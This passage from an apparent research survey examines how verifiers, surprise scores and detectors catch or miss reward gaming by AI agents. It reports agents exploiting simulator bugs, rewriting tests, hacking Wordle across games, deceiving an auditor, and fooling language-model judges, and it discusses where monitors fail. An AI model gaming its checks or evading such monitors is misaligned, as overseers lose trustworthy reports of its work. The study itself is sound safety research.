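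This filter was essential for the weaker of the two language models tested, which worked in a household environment called ALFWorld. On average, 43.2 per cent of its actions were invalid, and an invalid action presumably produces much the same reply every time. Without the filter, these transitions dominated training, and the model's success rate on the household tasks fell to 2.9 per cent. Removing the filter caused no large drop when the recordings contained no invalid actions. A reward for predictability can therefore teach a model mostly about trivial, repetitive events, even when the data are fixed.

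With the filter, learning to predict also made the models better at acting. Success rates rose from 13.0 to 32.6 per cent in ALFWorld and from 31.9 to 38.8 per cent on the customer-service tasks of τ²-Bench. To check whether the gains came only from seeing more of the environment, the experimenters trained other copies on the same data but rewarded them only for correct formatting. Those copies reached 15.1 and 32.2 per cent. Further training on real task success brought the RWML models to 87.9 and 43.7 per cent, compared with 81.0 and 38.0 per cent for models trained without RWML.

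A prediction can still be empty, and here the choice of verifier matters. The experimenters replaced the embedding comparison with a much larger language model, which judged whether each prediction contained the important information:

| Reward for the prediction | ALFWorld (%) | τ²-Bench (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding comparison | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Judge, all or nothing | 14.5 | 31.3 |
| Judge, partial credit | 3.6 | 33.7 |
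| No training | 13.0 | 31.9 |

In one case the model predicted that the observation after going to a countertop would "describe the contents of countertop 1" or indicate anything special about it. The actual observation listed items including an apple, several knives and a potato. The judge gave the prediction full marks, although it named none of these items.

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* concludes that the embedding reward is less open to gaming than the judge's reward. The large difference in ALFWorld fits that conclusion, but the main evidence is task success and an example, not a count of the predictions that gamed each reward. The stronger model, which was used on τ²-Bench, lost much less from the switch to the judge. When the judge gave partial credit, that model still did slightly better than with no training.

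## Experiments on agents known to game their reward

An empty prediction that earns full marks is a small case of reward gaming, and agents that act have found much larger ones. A direct test of a verifier would be to train a dynamics model on honest runs, let agents learn to game their reward, and check whether surprise is higher in the gaming runs. No published test of this kind seems to exist, although one may have gone unnoticed. The available evidence is indirect and comes from well-documented exploits, detectors that don't model dynamics, and systems that use a dynamics model to forecast behaviour instead of scoring it.

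### Which exploits break learned expectations

In OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, the hiders earn 1 when all of them are hidden and −1 when a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers earn the opposite. Dharna and colleagues recount that the first version of the playground had no edges, and the hiders picked up a wall and ran away with it forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The box surfing and ramp pushing described earlier came after OpenAI enclosed the area. OpenAI says that agents often exploit an environment or its physics engine in ways nobody intended.

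Running away with a wall is ordinary motion, so surprise should stay low. Surprise should be high for the other two tricks under a model of ordinary physics, but not under one whose training data already contain them. If a model's data come from the simulator but end before any agent found surfing, surprise may be high for the first few rides. It may also be high for strategies from the same period that the designers had hoped for, such as hiders wedging blocks into doorways and seekers using ramps to get over walls. One-step prediction should handle these strategies better than a test of familiarity, because a block moving toward a doorway follows the same physics as any other moving block.

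Other cases are harder to classify. In an early *StarCraft II* experiment, agents left the area where the simulator let them control their units. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought well, so the reward rose. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) rewarded agents in the shooting game *Riverraid* for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents triggered a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level while the game continued. In a traffic simulation from the same paper, an agent stopped a car from joining a motorway because this raised the average speed.

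The table below rates how surprising each case should be to an accurate model that receives the agent's commands and learned only from normal runs. The ratings are inferences from the descriptions, since nobody has measured the actual surprise.

| Exploit | Expected surprise | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seeker surfs on a box | High | The box moves with nobody pushing it from the ground |
| Hider pushes a ramp through a wall | High | Walls normally stop ramps |
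| *StarCraft II* units leave the control area | High after the handover | The units no longer follow the agent's commands |
| *Riverraid* plane stays at the start | High | The plane normally flies on |
| Hider runs away with a wall | Low | People and walls move as usual |
| Car never joins the motorway | Low | Traffic flows normally past a stopped car |

A model that isn't given the commands might miss the *Riverraid* bug, because a still picture is easy to predict from other still pictures. The surgical monitor had the same problem with a frozen camera.

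### Raising the average speed by stopping a car

Pan and colleagues ran the first systematic study of how reward gaming depends on an agent's capability. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations: traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the video game *Riverraid*. They then trained policies whose networks varied in size by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With five of the nine rewards, performance on the true objective fell as the networks grew. In four of those cases the fall was abrupt, which they call a phase transition.

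The stopped car was one of the four. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded average speed. Smaller networks merged the car onto the motorway, which slowed the other drivers a little, while larger ones held it on the slip road. Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 travel at 20 metres per second. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 22, and the average speed across all 21 rises to 20.95. Over a one-kilometre trip, merging gives everyone a 50-second commute. If the car stops and takes ten minutes, the other 20 drivers save less than five seconds each, but the average commute rises to 72 seconds.

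In the epidemic simulation, the larger policy imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but did not account for the political backlash from restricting people before they see signs of infection. A good dynamics model could predict both the epidemic and the traffic accurately, so neither policy would stand out. The flawed rewards didn't look bad in advance either, since in most cases they correlated positively with the true reward, even on the behaviour of the fully trained policy.

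Because the change can be sudden, tests on small networks may not predict it. Pan and colleagues therefore proposed a detection task called Polynomaly. A detector receives one trusted policy, usually a small network with moderate performance, and classifies other policies as acceptable or problematic. One of the researchers labelled the policies by their true reward and left out the ambiguous ones.

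Their detectors compare policies, with no dynamics model involved. They run the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compare the probabilities that it and the trusted policy $Q$ give to each action in the current state. One measure is the Hellinger distance, which for a finite list of actions is

$$H(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_a\Big(\sqrt{P(a)}-\sqrt{Q(a)}\Big)^2 .$$

If the trusted policy accelerates with probability 0.9 and brakes with probability 0.1, a policy with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 is at a distance of about 0.01, and one with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 is at 0.40. The detector takes either the mean or the range of these distances over the run. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a similar measure built from KL divergences.

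These are the chances that a random problematic policy gets a higher score than a random acceptable one, so guessing would give 50 per cent:

| Task and flaw in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon (%) | Mean Hellinger (%) | Range of Hellinger (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0 | 81.0 | 76.2 |
| Merging, only part of the road measured | 16 (9) | 74.6 | 74.6 | 57.1 |
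| Merging, speed in place of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7 | 55.4 | 71.4 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9 | 88.9 | 74.1 |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2 | 59.5 | 88.1 |

Every detector falls below 60 per cent on at least one task, and nobody would know beforehand which detector to trust. The samples are also very small. In the first row, 81.0 per cent means 17 of 21 pairs were in the right order. Pan and colleagues also report the best F-1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of problems caught. All three detectors reached 0.824 on the first task, but a detector that flagged all ten policies would get the same score.

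Comparing policies could reveal the stopped car, since the trusted policy would have merged, but both averages were close to chance on that task. A policy that merged more skilfully than the trusted one would choose different actions too, so distance alone can't distinguish gaming from improvement. Pan and colleagues suggest using detectors during training to discourage gaming, but warn that the policy would then be optimised against the detector.

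The sudden rise in reward gaming remains hard to predict. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of gaming as the first training step at which at least half of an agent's sampled runs game the reward. Agents that gamed more at the start of training did not always reach onset earlier, and other parts of the training procedure also affected the timing. *SimHack* therefore bases its predictions on a few earlier training runs in the same environment.

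The change can also happen within one session. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), language-model agents played ten games of *Wordle* in a row, with memory of earlier games, and could find the hidden solution. Three of the five models did so. They often needed several games to discover the trick, but after using it once they almost always used it again. A monitor that predicts each game from the previous ones would have to catch the first hack, because the later ones would be predictable from it.

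### Letting people judge imagined behaviour

A dynamics model can also reveal gaming before the agent has done anything. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) built such a system, called ReQueST, in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. The agent's reward comes from an ensemble of networks that learn from a person's labels, which mark each step as good, unsafe or neutral. These networks may mistake a useless state for a good one, and an agent that maximises their output will then head for it. ReQueST searches for such mistakes in imagination by choosing the trajectory

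$$\tau^*=\arg\max_{\tau}\;\big[J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)\big].$$

Here $\log p(\tau)$ is the log-probability the dynamics model assigns to the trajectory, so a higher $\lambda$ makes the imagined behaviour more realistic. $J$ measures how useful it would be to have a person label the trajectory. In one version, $J$ is the predicted reward, so the person sees behaviour to which the networks assign high reward and can mark it as useless. Other versions of $J$ favour low predicted reward, disagreement among the networks, or novelty. The networks then retrain on the new labels, and the search starts again.

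In one experiment, an agent moved around a square with a goal near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. During training it always started at the lower left, so it rarely came near the trap. In the final test it started at the upper right. Methods that used feedback only on real trajectories never learned to recognise the trap, and their agents fell into it in 75 per cent of test runs. ReQueST's networks recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. The networks also rarely classified a neutral or unsafe state as good, so the agent had few errors to exploit.

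The best value of $\lambda$ varied between tasks. Reddy and colleagues had designed the square task so that only a low $\lambda$ would work, because the search had to jump to places that the training runs never reached. In a car-racing game, trajectories that strictly followed the dynamics model worked best. Simulator bugs make $\lambda$ hard to choose. With a high $\lambda$, the search avoids events to which the model assigns a low probability, such as a ramp passing through a wall, so people may never see the trick they ought to reject. With a low $\lambda$, they may have to judge many events that no agent could bring about.

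A program that knew the true reward supplied all of these labels. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) repeated the approach with people in a three-dimensional environment. They spent 160 hours exploring safely to provide data for the dynamics model and 10 hours sketching how the reward should rise and fall over a clip. This was enough for the method to work, but people can reject only the gaming they can see in the predicted images, as in the case of the vault and the camera.

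### Forecasting what an agent would learn

Another approach uses forecasts to decide what an agent should learn from. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) describe it in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. When the agent experiences a new transition, the method makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of updates, one with the transition and one without. A dynamics model then rolls out the two resulting policies, and an evaluator scores each rollout by

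$$\hat G=\hat r_0+\gamma\,\hat r_1+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}\hat r_{n-1}+\gamma^n\,\hat V.$$

A learned reward model supplies $\hat r_t$, the predicted reward at step $t$, and a value network supplies $\hat V$, an estimate of the return after the rollout ends. Both networks stay frozen during the comparison. If the policy that learned from the transition scores lower, the agent discards that transition.

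The evaluator first has to learn from data that contains no gaming. For example, in a small grid world called Box Moving, the agent steps on arrows that move a box up or down, and the designer wants the box to go up. The full version also has a button that gives a spurious 5 points, and to press it repeatedly the agent must step on a down arrow between presses. If each upward move earns 1 point and each downward move loses 1, alternating between the button and the down arrow earns 4 points every two steps, while alternating between two up arrows earns 2. An ordinary learner will therefore prefer the button. But an evaluator that learned without the button, and predicts zero reward for pressing it, scores the button policy at −1 and the up-arrow policy at 2. The agent then discards the transition that would have taught it to press the button.

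Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four grid worlds and three simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics engine, with ten training runs for each. In all seven tasks, it performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while the ordinary learner gamed the reward. They also tried a simpler remedy, in which the agent learns from every transition but gets its rewards from a frozen copy of the early reward model:

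| Task | How the agent can game the reward | Result with only a frozen reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Box Moving | Press a button that pays 5 | Matches training on the true reward |
| Absent Supervisor | Cross a forbidden cell when nobody is watching | True performance collapses |
| Tomato Watering | Use a bucket that makes all tomatoes look watered | True performance drops |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Flip a switch that makes rocks pay 10 | Matches |
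| Reacher (robot arm) | Hold the arm over a hidden button that pays 50 | Matches |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | Cause a sensor fault by landing hard at speed | Matches on average, but one run collapses |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | Cause a sensor fault by running with the front too low | Matches |

In five of the seven tasks, a reward model trained before any gaming occurred was enough without forecasts. The forecasts clearly helped in Absent Supervisor. In Tomato Watering, the method worked only when the experimenters supplied a dynamics model that tracked the real tomatoes. A model of the agent's observations would have predicted that all the tomatoes were watered.

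The main experiments all used the true dynamics for the forecasts. Opryshko and colleagues tried a learned dynamics model only in Box Moving, where they trained a small network on 50 episodes of random behaviour and then froze it. The agent still avoided the button and performed as well as it had with the true dynamics. The model doesn't have to be exact, because it rolls out both policies and only their ranking matters. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since Box Moving is simple enough for random behaviour to explore thoroughly.

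Another experiment comes close to testing surprise as a defence against gaming. To save time, the method makes forecasts only when the observed reward differs from the predicted one by at least 0.05. This difference measures surprise at the reward rather than at the next state. When the agent instead discarded every such transition without a forecast, it failed to reach the best performance in Box Moving because it also discarded useful information. In another variant of the task, the extra 5 points came from a cell that didn't interfere with moving the box up. The forecasts let the agent learn from this reward, which a surprise limit alone would have rejected because it was just as unexpected as the button's.

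The method has a guarantee, but its condition is demanding. If the evaluator's estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the true return for both policies, the agent rejects any transition that would lower the true return by more than $2\epsilon$. With exact dynamics and enough rollouts, the evaluator's error is at most

$$\epsilon=(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{n-1})\,e_r+\gamma^n\,e_V,$$

where $e_r$ is the reward model's largest error and $e_V$ is the value network's. The grid worlds used $\gamma=0.95$ and $n=30$. If the largest errors are 0.1 and 5, $\epsilon$ is about 2.6, and the guarantee covers only losses above 5.3 points. As with the safe planning horizon, a designer can't read these maximum errors off a set of recordings.

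In Absent Supervisor, increasing the number of supervisors from one to ten also made the method less consistent at rejecting bad transitions, even though the change affected only what the agent saw. The forecasts made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. Opryshko and colleagues don't expect the method to stop the boat in *CoastRunners* from circling, because a reward model that has learned to give high scores for hitting targets would also give high scores for hitting more of them.

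They also examined penalising distance from a safe policy. For each of ten training runs, they asked whether any penalty weight would rank the agent trained on the true reward above both the safe policy and the gaming one. In Rocks and Diamonds, no weight did so in any run, with either of two distance measures. A weight strong enough to rule out the switch also ruled out the improvement over the safe policy. Using distance in Pan's detectors has the same problem.

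### Tampered measurements

In Tomato Watering, the bucket changes what the agent observes but leaves the tomatoes dry. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four text datasets around this kind of deception in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. Each example has several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer that isn't used to train the detector. When all the measurements are positive, the example is a *real positive* if the desired outcome happened and a *fake positive* if it didn't.

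One dataset turns the vault and its camera into short Python programs. Each vault contains a diamond that a robber may remove. Three checks then test how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the vault's printed description includes a diamond. In one fake positive, the diamond is gone, but a rock of equal hardness passes one check and altered code passes the other two. The other datasets contain stories about an AI that may deceive an auditor about its profits, text edits that imitate the effect of a missing condition, and functions that pass their tests but are wrong.

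Roger and colleagues trained language models to predict the measurements, then looked for ways to separate real positives from fake ones. A detector could use labels only from a trusted set of simple, tamper-free examples. The baseline most similar to a surprise score uses the model's confidence that all the measurements will be positive, because tampering might make that outcome less certain.

Confidence was not a reliable guide. On three of the four datasets, classifiers that used the model's internal vectors did better than the simple baselines. On the stories, the baselines failed or tended to rank fake positives above real ones. On the functions, the baselines did better than the other methods, but every method did far worse than a classifier trained on the true answers. The paper gives conflicting accounts of how close the best methods came to such a classifier on the Python vaults.

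One of the better methods trains a classifier on cases where the measurements disagree, which suggests a failed attempt at something like tampering. The method needs these failed attempts, and an agent that has learned to fool every check at once would provide none. The benchmark can't show how much this matters, because the experimenters created the tampering themselves and no agent learned to evade a detector.

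Later work on similar methods also had mixed results. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, looked for anomalies in the internal features of language models trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

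### Agents that write and run software

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists ways that software agents interfere with measurements, such as rewriting tests and exploiting logs and programming interfaces. A language model that predicts the results of actions, as in RWML, could in principle check such an agent. If the model predicts that a change will break the tests but the agent reports that they all pass, the mismatch is a reason to investigate. But if the model also sees that the agent has edited the tests, an accurate model will predict that they pass, and there will be no mismatch. It is unclear whether anyone has tried using dynamics models to check software agents' actions or claimed results.

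A language model's surprisal, which measures how improbable a text is under the model, responds to some kinds of interference. The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) altered models' answers while the models were still writing them. Surprisal rose after the change in all 19 models, although the models almost never reported the tampering. An agent that games its reward, however, writes the offending commands itself, so it probably assigns them a fairly high probability.

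Asking a language model to judge the transcript directly may not work either. In *BenchShield* (2026), a model received the task, the agent's trajectory and the reported outcome for runs from 26 tasks, and classified each run by whether the agent had gamed the reward. It was right 36.4 per cent of the time, missing 65 per cent of the gaming runs and wrongly flagging 62.5 per cent of the honest ones. *BenchShield* concludes that the trajectory alone contains too little information. That may be too strong, since reversing the model's verdicts would have made them better than guessing. Still, the benchmark's final labels also rely on evidence from outside the transcript. The grader's source code shows which actions could have affected the score, and the outcome record shows whether the agent's attempt did.

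## Comparison with fixed reward checks

All fixed reward checks rely on someone deciding beforehand which facts about the outcome will count. This is why an outcome record can settle a case that a transcript leaves open. Wan and colleagues group these checks by whether they examine the final state, the whole trajectory or the physical limits on movement. Each type requires the designer to know something different.

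### Goals, margins and barriers

A goal test returns true or false for a state, usually the last one. It needs the exact positions of the objects involved. A physics simulator provides these, but a camera only allows an estimate, so robot researchers use goal tests almost entirely in simulation. There the tests take almost no computation, and the same test can rank policies, filter training data or serve as a reward. SimpleVLA-RL (Wan et al.) used a simulator's success test as its only reward. Its robot policy started from one demonstration per task and reached near-perfect success.

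A goal test on the last state ignores how the robot got there. *Signal temporal logic*, a formal language for requirements that unfold over time, covers the whole trajectory. A program scores each run by its *satisfaction margin*, which is positive if the run meets the requirement, negative if it doesn't, and close to zero if it barely meets or misses it. The margin is the smallest value over the run for a condition that must always hold, and the largest for one that must hold eventually. If two conditions must both hold, the margin is the smaller of their two margins.

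Suppose the force on the rod must always stay below 10 newtons, and the block must eventually come within 5 mm of its target. To make the two margins comparable, divide each by its limit:

| Step | Force (N) | Force margin | Distance (mm) | Distance margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 0.4 | 40 | −7.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.2 | 22 | −3.4 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.1 | 9 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.4 |

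The smallest force margin is 0.1 and the largest distance margin is 0.4, so the run passes with an overall margin of 0.1. If a policy instead pushes the block to within 3 mm at step 3 and drags it back to 22 mm at step 4, the distance margin is still 0.4, because the block got close enough at one step. The logic can also express the right requirement, that the block arrive and stay, which would give a margin of −3.4, but the designer has to think of including it.

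A *barrier function* addresses safety instead of success. It assigns each state a number that is negative if the state is unsafe, and it comes with a proof that the robot can always keep the number from becoming negative. For an arm moving towards an obstacle at speed $v$, with distance $d$ left and maximum braking $a$, one such function is

$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{2a},$$

the remaining distance minus the braking distance. At 1 metre per second, with braking of 5 m/s² and 0.15 m to go, $h=0.15-0.10=0.05$. Full braking keeps $h$ constant, so the arm can still stop in time. The proof covers every movement that the assumed dynamics allow, including movements nobody has imagined. If the brakes really manage only 3 m/s², though, the arm needs 0.167 m and hits the obstacle.

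A *reachability check* tests one plan at a time. It computes every state the robot could reach while following the plan, allowing for tracking errors, and rejects the plan if any of them overlaps an obstacle. The check overestimates this set of states, so it also rejects some safe plans. Wan and colleagues describe an experiment in which a simulated arm learned a task next to a person. A safety layer allowed an action only if the arm could still stop before the person came within its range. The layer also improved the learned policy, because dangerous collisions no longer ended training episodes early. Neither a barrier nor a reachability check defines the task, so a robot that never moves will usually satisfy both.

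These guarantees are only as fixed as the dynamics they rely on, and some safety filters compute reachability inside a learned world model. Some barrier functions are also neural networks that approximate the function in the proof. Wan and colleagues point out that one well-known study of such networks skipped the separate verification step that the guarantee requires.

### A physical law as a reward

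Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, turned Newton's second law into a reward for a video generator. Under a constant force such as gravity, acceleration is constant, so an object's velocity changes by the same amount in every frame. Their method, NewtonRewards, uses a frozen network to measure *optical flow*, which is how far each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. If $\phi_t$ is the flow at frame $t$, the penalty is

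$$\lVert\phi_{t+1}-2\phi_t+\phi_{t-1}\rVert^2.$$

An object that falls by 2, 4 and then 6 pixels in successive frames gets a penalty of $(6-8+2)^2=0$. If it falls by 2, 4 and then 4 pixels, as though something were holding it up, the penalty is $(4-8+2)^2=4$. But an object that never moves also gets a penalty of zero, as does an empty scene.

When Le and colleagues trained the generator on this penalty alone, objects disappeared from the clips. The same loophole produced motionless clips under surprise rewards. They prevented the disappearances with a second term, called mass conservation, which compares V-JEPA 2's encoding of the generated clip with its encoding of a simulated reference clip. In practice, this term checks whether the picture still contains the right objects.

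They tested the rewards on OpenSora, a video generator that they had already trained on 50,000 simulated clips of objects falling, flying and sliding on ramps. These are the reductions in error compared with that generator:

| Reward | Position error (%) | Velocity error (%) | Acceleration error (%) | Average of five measures (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both terms | 12.4 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 9.8 |
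| Constant acceleration only | 3.9 | 2.0 | 23.8 | 8.1 |
| Mass conservation only | −1.0 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Match to simulated optical flow | 5.1 | −0.3 | 18.1 | 7.6 |

The version that made objects disappear has by far the lowest acceleration error, and its average is less than two points behind the best. A designer who measured only compliance with the enforced law would have picked this version, even though it lowered its error by removing objects.

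The formula as written may even favour an empty scene over a correct one, because it compares the flow at the same pixels in successive frames. When a small ball passes a pixel, the flow there jumps from zero to the ball's speed and back, so even a ball that falls correctly leaves a residual that an empty scene would not.

NewtonRewards is also only partly fixed. Newton's law doesn't depend on training data, but learned networks produce both the optical flow and the encodings, and a generator could exploit errors in either. No published study seems to have compared this kind of reward directly with a surprise score. *Video Generation Models* (2026), a survey, discusses NewtonRewards alongside learned physics rewards but treats it as a different approach. Le and colleagues compared NewtonRewards only with rewards for matching a simulated clip, and the surprise results from Yuan and colleagues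 come from other generators and another benchmark.

### Fixed and learned checks compared

The comparison depends on what the designer needs from the check:

| | Fixed check | Surprise or model uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unforeseen failures | Missed unless a rule happens to cover them | Sometimes caught, if the model finds them implausible |
| Exact state | Usually needed | Camera images may be enough |
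| Harmless novelty | Passes if the rule describes only the goal | Often raises the score |
| Cost | Expert work for each task, then very cheap | Recordings and training, then cheap |
| Auditability | People can read the rule | People can only test the model |
| Resistance to search | Strong where a proof covers all behaviour, otherwise weak | No guarantee |

A fixed rule can produce false alarms too. A bouncing ball might fall at 4 and then 6 pixels per frame and rise at 5 in the next. Its penalty under the constant-acceleration rule is $(-5-12+4)^2=169$, about 40 times the penalty for the object that hung in the air, although the bounce obeys the laws of physics. In a robot safety tool that Wan and colleagues discuss, a fixed test for entering an unsafe region went off in two of 50 runs (4 per cent) in which nobody had tried to cause trouble. Designers often choose about the same false-alarm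 rate for a learned monitor. Unlike with a learned monitor, though, a person can look up the fixed rule and decide whether the alarm made sense.

Language models have made rules easier to write but somewhat harder to audit. In the Eureka system, a language model writes reward code, and the system keeps the code that trains policies to do well on a separate measure of the task. Other systems use generated code to monitor a robot. One of them, Code-as-Monitor, tests beforehand that the code runs, but not that it captures what the task requires. People can still read these generated rules, but the rules are fixed only in the sense that they are written before the run.

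Wan and colleagues describe the overall trade-off as one between *availability* and *credibility*. A verifier's availability is high if its verdicts come early and often and take few resources to produce. Its credibility is how much can be learned about the task from a high score. They find that credibility falls as availability rises across the verifiers in their survey. Human judgement is the most credible and the least available, followed by fixed rules and then separately trained judges. Surprise and model uncertainty are the most available, since a robot with a world model already computes most of what they need. They are also the least direct evidence, because the model gives a good score to any failure it doesn't detect.

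This is a pattern across broad categories, and nobody has measured all these verifiers on a common scale. A goal test in a simulator is highly available and fairly credible. With a physical robot, the test becomes either less available, because someone must install equipment to track the objects, or less credible, because their estimated positions contain errors.

Evidence on the credibility of learned verifiers is also scarcest for behaviour optimised against them, the case that matters most for training. Every agreement rate that Wan and colleagues collected comes from behaviour that was not optimised against the verifier. For robots, there is no shared benchmark of how easily a policy can exploit a learned verifier, so the developers of each reward model report on their own model. Accuracy can fall even without such optimisation. One verifier was eight percentage points less accurate on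 videos from a world model than on real recordings of the same tasks, which its developers attribute to visual artefacts in the generated videos.

### Passing the test without doing the task

A policy trained on a goal test can also learn to pass the test without doing the task, for example by using the simulator exploits described earlier. Wan and colleagues note that researchers have not yet demonstrated this problem on robots, but have demonstrated it on language models that had to infer a general rule from examples and were tested on their final answers. If such a test covers only the given examples, a model can pass by listing their answers without finding any rule.

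A goal test may also pass runs that complete the task but cause harm along the way. Several robot benchmarks now check safety separately from success, and Wan and colleagues report that, across these benchmarks, policies that complete more tasks are not safer. Choosing policies by their success rate therefore doesn't select for safety, even if each of the goal test's verdicts is correct.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews et al., 2026) reduces this problem by checking actions as well as outcomes. Gaia2 is a benchmark for language-model agents that carry out tasks on a simulated phone with apps such as email, contacts and calendars. For each scenario, people wrote down the changes that a correct solution must make. The verifier compares each change the agent makes with this list and ignores actions that only read information. It requires exact matches for values such as ID numbers and uses a language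 model to judge free text. It also checks the timing of actions and the order of those that depend on each other.

The number of changes has to match as well. If the task is to update some contacts and the agent also deletes one, the run fails, even though no rule forbids deleting contacts. A fixed check can therefore catch unforeseen misbehaviour if it lists what is allowed instead of what is forbidden, but it also rejects good solutions that the check's designers didn't think of.

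Froger and colleagues compared this verifier with a language-model judge working alone, on 450 runs that people had labelled:

| Verifier | Agreement with labels | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language-model judge alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Fixed checks plus judge | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Without the fixed checks, nearly half of the runs that the judge passed were failures. Adding the checks improved both precision (the share of passed runs that succeeded) and recall (the share of successful runs that passed).

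The language model judge remains the weak point of the combination. Froger and colleagues report "judge-hacking", where an agent gets the judge to accept a wrong answer, and they built checks against it into the verifier. An agent might do this by overloading the judge with long or convoluted text. They measured the 0.99 precision on a fixed set of runs, so it doesn't show how well the verifier would work against an agent trained on its verdicts for a long time. Exact matching of the other fields would limit the damage, since a wrong identification number would fail the check regardless of the text submitted with it.

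### Drivers who slowed down too much

Fixed measures can also expose gaming that a surprise score would probably miss. Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) built simulated road users for testing self-driving cars in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*. The model learns from recorded traffic, and a user can adjust each driver's style with controls for safety, staying on the road, speed and acceleration. The speed control rewards moving and turning more slowly. The speed control's score is the increase in this reward when the user turns the control on.

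An early version of the model scored more than six times as high as the final one:

| Version | Speed-control score | Speed compared with recorded traffic (%) | Nearly stationary (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 51.3 | 61 | 75.9 |
| Final | 8.15 | 94.7 | 65.1 |

The early version scored much better on control, but it did so by bringing traffic to a halt. Lu and colleagues wanted drivers who were a little slower and still realistic. The problem showed up in two simple measures, the average speed compared with the recordings and the share of road users moving less than 10 cm per time step.

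The drop in speed is stronger evidence than the share of drivers who were nearly stationary. That share was three quarters in the early version and almost two thirds in the final version. Turning on the speed control raised the final version's share by only about two percentage points, so most of these drivers would have been standing still without it, presumably because they were parked or waiting in traffic.

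Surprise would probably have stayed low, as with the car that never joined the motorway. The two fixed measures worked because Lu and colleagues knew the normal traffic speed and guessed that stalling might be a problem. They used the measures only for evaluation, and trained the model to imitate traffic that matched a style label. If they had instead trained it to keep average speed up, it could have stopped half of the cars and run the other half at 190 per cent of normal speed, and the average would still have been 95 per cent.

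### Surprise as a reason to look again

Some methods use a learned model only for prediction and a fixed rule to define failure. For example, a dynamics model can predict the next few seconds, and a program can then compute the predicted trajectory's temporal-logic margin, which is negative if the trajectory breaks the rule. Suppose the predicted margin is 0.1 and, in 95 per cent of held-out cases, the prediction was too high by no more than 0.15. The real margin could then be as low as −0.05, so the monitor warns the operator before a failure occurs. The 95 per cent figure is a conformal guarantee, which no longer applies if the policy trains against the monitor.

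Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, use surprise differently. They train models to generate videos of robots doing tasks. Earlier rewards gave high scores to clips with little motion, simplified backgrounds, or mistakes hidden by blur or shadow. PhysForce's gate blocks some such clips by setting limits on image quality and motion. Li and colleagues instead try to establish whether the robot did the task.

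A multimodal language model first describes 32 frames without access to the robot's task, which makes the description less likely to be biased toward the expected outcome. It then extracts the requirements from the instruction, freezes them, and compares them with the description. Next, it re-examines doubtful frames with the help of a motion tracker. The model also receives Yuan and colleagues' surprise score as a prompt to re-examine the clip, but the score never enters the reward. Li and colleagues state that the score doesn't guarantee physical validity, and the model has to check it against the frames.

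Fixed rules then turn the verdict into a number. The model puts task completion $T$, physical plausibility $P$ and visual quality $V$ into a few set grades, and the reward is

$$R=(0.7\,T+0.2\,P+0.1\,V)(0.5+0.5\,P).$$

A completed task with plausible motion and a clear picture earns a reward of 1. If the task fails but the motion and picture are perfect, the formula gives $(0+0.2+0.1)\times1=0.3$, which would reward the generator for a failed task. A gate therefore sets the reward to zero if the model detects that the task failed or can't verify something essential. If a tool breaks down, the clip doesn't count.

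Li and colleagues tested versions of this system on 80 clips chosen to probe reward gaming. In 60 of them the task had failed or the outcome wasn't visible, so the reward should have been zero. The other 20 contained real progress. They used two language models, Doubao 2.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next:

| Version | Wrongly rewarded, of 60 (Doubao) | Wrongly rewarded, of 60 (Qwen) | Wrongly given zero, of 20 (Doubao) | Wrongly given zero, of 20 (Qwen) |
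| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct scoring | 50 | 57 | 1 | 0 |
| With separate description, second look and motion tracking | 37 | 47 | 3 | 3 |
| Surprise added | 40 | 52 | 3 | 3 |
| Audit of requirements added | 48 | 51 | 3 | 1 |
| Gate added (full system) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Full system without surprise | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Full system without motion tracking | 6 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The gate accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Without the gate, adding surprise slightly increased the errors. With it, removing surprise led to a few more errors of both kinds. But removing the motion tracker had almost the same effect, so surprise may help simply because it makes the model check again.

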